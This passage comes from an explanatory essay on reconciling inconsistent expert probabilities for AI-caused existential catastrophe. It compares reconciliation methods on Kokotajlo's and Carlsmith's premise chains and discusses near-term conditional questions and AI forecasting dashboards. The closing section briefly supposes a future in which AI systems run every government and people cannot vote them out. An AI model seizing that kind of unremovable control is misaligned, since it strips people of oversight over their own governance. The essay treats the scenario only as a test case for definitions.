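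The last column minimises the squared changes in the log-odds of all seven answers. There is no simple formula for this, but a spreadsheet solver finds the adjusted values quickly. No premise exceeds 100%, and the last two hardly move. The total also falls to 49.8%, less than a third of the way from the product to the direct estimate. Most of Kokotajlo's premises are so high that an error in their log-odds has little effect on the product, so on this scale the product is the steadier of his two figures. The same answers therefore give a total close to the direct estimate on one scale but closer to the product on the other.

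### Distances for small probabilities

Squared changes in probability work badly here. The superforecasters' two figures, 0.2% and 1%, have a squared difference of 0.008², or 0.000064, the same as for 50% and 50.8%. A fivefold difference in risk matters to an official deciding how much to spend on prevention, but it is almost nothing in squared error. In log-odds, the step from 0.2% to 1% is as large as the step from 50% to 83%.

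Lindley and colleagues reconciled a short chain of judgments on the probability scale. A man puts his chance of ever getting cancer at 40%, his chance of dying of it if he does at 70%, and his chance of dying of cancer at 35%. The first two multiply to 28%, and the reconciled figure is 31%. The formula weights his direct estimate of 35% by the sum of the squared premises, 0.40² + 0.70² = 0.65, and the product by 1, so the direct estimate gets 39% of the total weight. If both premises were 5%, it would get only 0.5%. Lindley and colleagues recognized this problem and remarked that log-odds may suit small probabilities better.

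Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari's weighted logarithmic divergence is another option for a chain, and it fits the earlier theory more closely. Applied to six premises and a direct estimate, it gives a short result.

1. There are seven possible worlds. In six of them, some premise is the first to fail, and in the seventh all are true.
2. The six terms for the premises add up to the divergence between the corrected weights on these worlds and the weights that the judge's premises imply.
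3. If the corrected chance that all are true is P, the cheapest way to get there is to change the six failing worlds in proportion. The cost is then the divergence between P and the product.
4. The direct estimate adds the divergence between P and itself. The sum of the two is smallest when the log-odds of P are exactly halfway between the log-odds of the product and those of the direct estimate.

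The number of premises no longer affects the result directly. Adding ten safe premises changes the result only through their effect on the product, without giving more weight to the direct estimate. For Kokotajlo the halfway point is 54%. Under the logarithmic score, with each premise counted only if the earlier ones come true, this corrected set scores 0.047 better than his original answers, whatever the outcome. Squared changes in log-odds do not guarantee an improvement, because they do not correspond to a proper scoring rule.

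The table compares the four distances on Kokotajlo's answers, and on an invented judge who gives the superforecasters' seven medians as his own.

| What the analyst minimises | Kokotajlo: 43.5% against 65% | Invented judge: 0.2% against 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes in probabilities | 58% | 0.2% |
| Squared changes in logarithms | 61% | 0.8% |
| Squared changes in log-odds | 50% | 0.6% |
| Logarithmic divergence | 54% | 0.5% |

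Squared error almost completely discards the invented judge's direct estimate and pushes Kokotajlo's sixth premise up against the limit of 100%. The divergence seems the best default, since it stays within the limits, treats rare events sensibly and does not depend on how many steps the argument is divided into. Giving the two figures equal weight is still a choice, though, and an analyst with reason to trust one more could move towards it on the log-odds scale. The analyst should publish the result as "between 50% and 61%, depending on the method", beside the 43.5% and the 65%.

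### Questions that resolve sooner

Nobody will be able to score these estimates for decades, and even in 2070 a single outcome would be weak evidence about the accuracy of most of them. A future without a catastrophe is compatible with both a coherent 1% and a coherent 30%, and the theorem about accuracy does not show which is better.

A partial reply is to tie the distant event to nearer ones. McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three forecasters with excellent records. The interviewees gave their probability of extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions for eight other forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters. They judged how likely each event was and how much it would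 change their own probability of extinction.

From these answers they calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change his forecast. A question scores low if it is about an event that would greatly change his forecast but has almost no chance of happening. Nine of the 13 new questions they compared scored higher than all ten popular AI questions taken from forecasting sites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The comparison is rough because there were only eight judges and they answered quickly. Even the best question reached only about 6% of the maximum possible score.

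Such questions also add a coherence check. Suppose a judge gives 10% to disempowerment by 2070 and 20% to some warning event by 2030, and says that the event would raise his estimate to 30%. If the event does not happen, his estimate has to fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If he says that he would stay at 10%, he has contradicted himself, and the analyst can detect this without waiting for 2030. In 2030 she can also check whether he moves to 30% or 5%.

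The outcome in 2030 will let us score his 20% but not his 30%. Near-term questions therefore help most with early premises, such as whether the systems are possible. They give much less evidence about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of power.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs every week, and each model does its own research before answering. In September 2026, the median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Earlier that year, a panel of human experts gave 2% by 2050 on a similar question.

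The models also forecast the best score any AI system will have on a broad index of capabilities in March 2027, and how the risk depends on that score. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. To be coherent, its forecasts for lower scores must fall enough to offset this rise. An analyst can check this now, and in March 2027 she can compare the new forecasts with what the conditional forecasts implied, allowing for other events since.

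A premise chain consists almost entirely of conditional questions, and there is reason to be careful with AI forecasts on them. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that the models the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional ones.

### Errors that leave no gap

An error shared by all thirteen answers in the proposed interview will not show up as a gap between them. Carlsmith names two possible sources of such error in his own estimate. The people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being concerned about it, and he suspects that specific pictures of the future like his are generally wrong.

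Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups, along with his own, against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin. An average of the first three groups' forecasts would have been too low, however coherent each forecaster was.

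This is a reason to score every judge on near-term questions, use the results to judge which way each tends to err, and recruit people who disagree. McCaslin and colleagues' participants were all either concerned experts or sceptical superforecasters, so they could not separate the effect of views on AI from the effect of forecasting skill. A better panel would also include sceptical experts and worried forecasters. Even then, a good record on the speed of AI progress is weak evidence of good judgment about how governments would respond to a disaster.

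### Precise figures and loose definitions

A reconciled figure such as 54.5% looks like a measurement, and few readers will reconstruct what went into it. It therefore needs a warning even more than Carlsmith's tentative numbers do, which he gives because phrases like "significant risk" make it harder to see where people disagree. Rounding the figure and giving the range across methods helps. If a decision would be the same at 43.5% and at 65%, the analyst doesn't need to reconcile the two.

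Some disagreements come from different definitions of a word, and a calculation would only hide them. The experts in the 2026 Delphi survey judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, while the dashboard's forecast for the same year was 0.47%. These numbers may not conflict, because the survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, and the dashboard defined it as the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Hurricane Katrina did about $160 billion of damage by Carlsmith's figures, so it would have met the survey's financial threshold.

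The rule about parts and wholes should not be used to add up the survey's own figures, because its 18 risks can overlap. One disaster could involve a cyberattack, a dangerous capability and a race between companies. Each risk was put at more than 10%, so they add up to more than 180%, which would be incoherent if the risks excluded one another. GlobeNewswire reports the researchers' warning that the categories overlap and should not be combined into a single figure. The 18 answers imply only that a catastrophe of some kind is more than 10% likely.

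Judges may also give different probabilities for a premise because they define its terms differently. The product of Carlsmith's premise probabilities is about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' medians. If both chains stop at the fifth premise, the ratio falls to about 10, because the two disagree so much about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The analyst can look for other differences in definition by giving every judge the same short list of hypothetical futures and asking which ones count as existential catastrophes. One might be a world in which AI systems run every government and people live well but cannot vote them out. Judges who classify that case differently should answer the probability questions again under each definition, and the analyst should report the two sets of answers separately.
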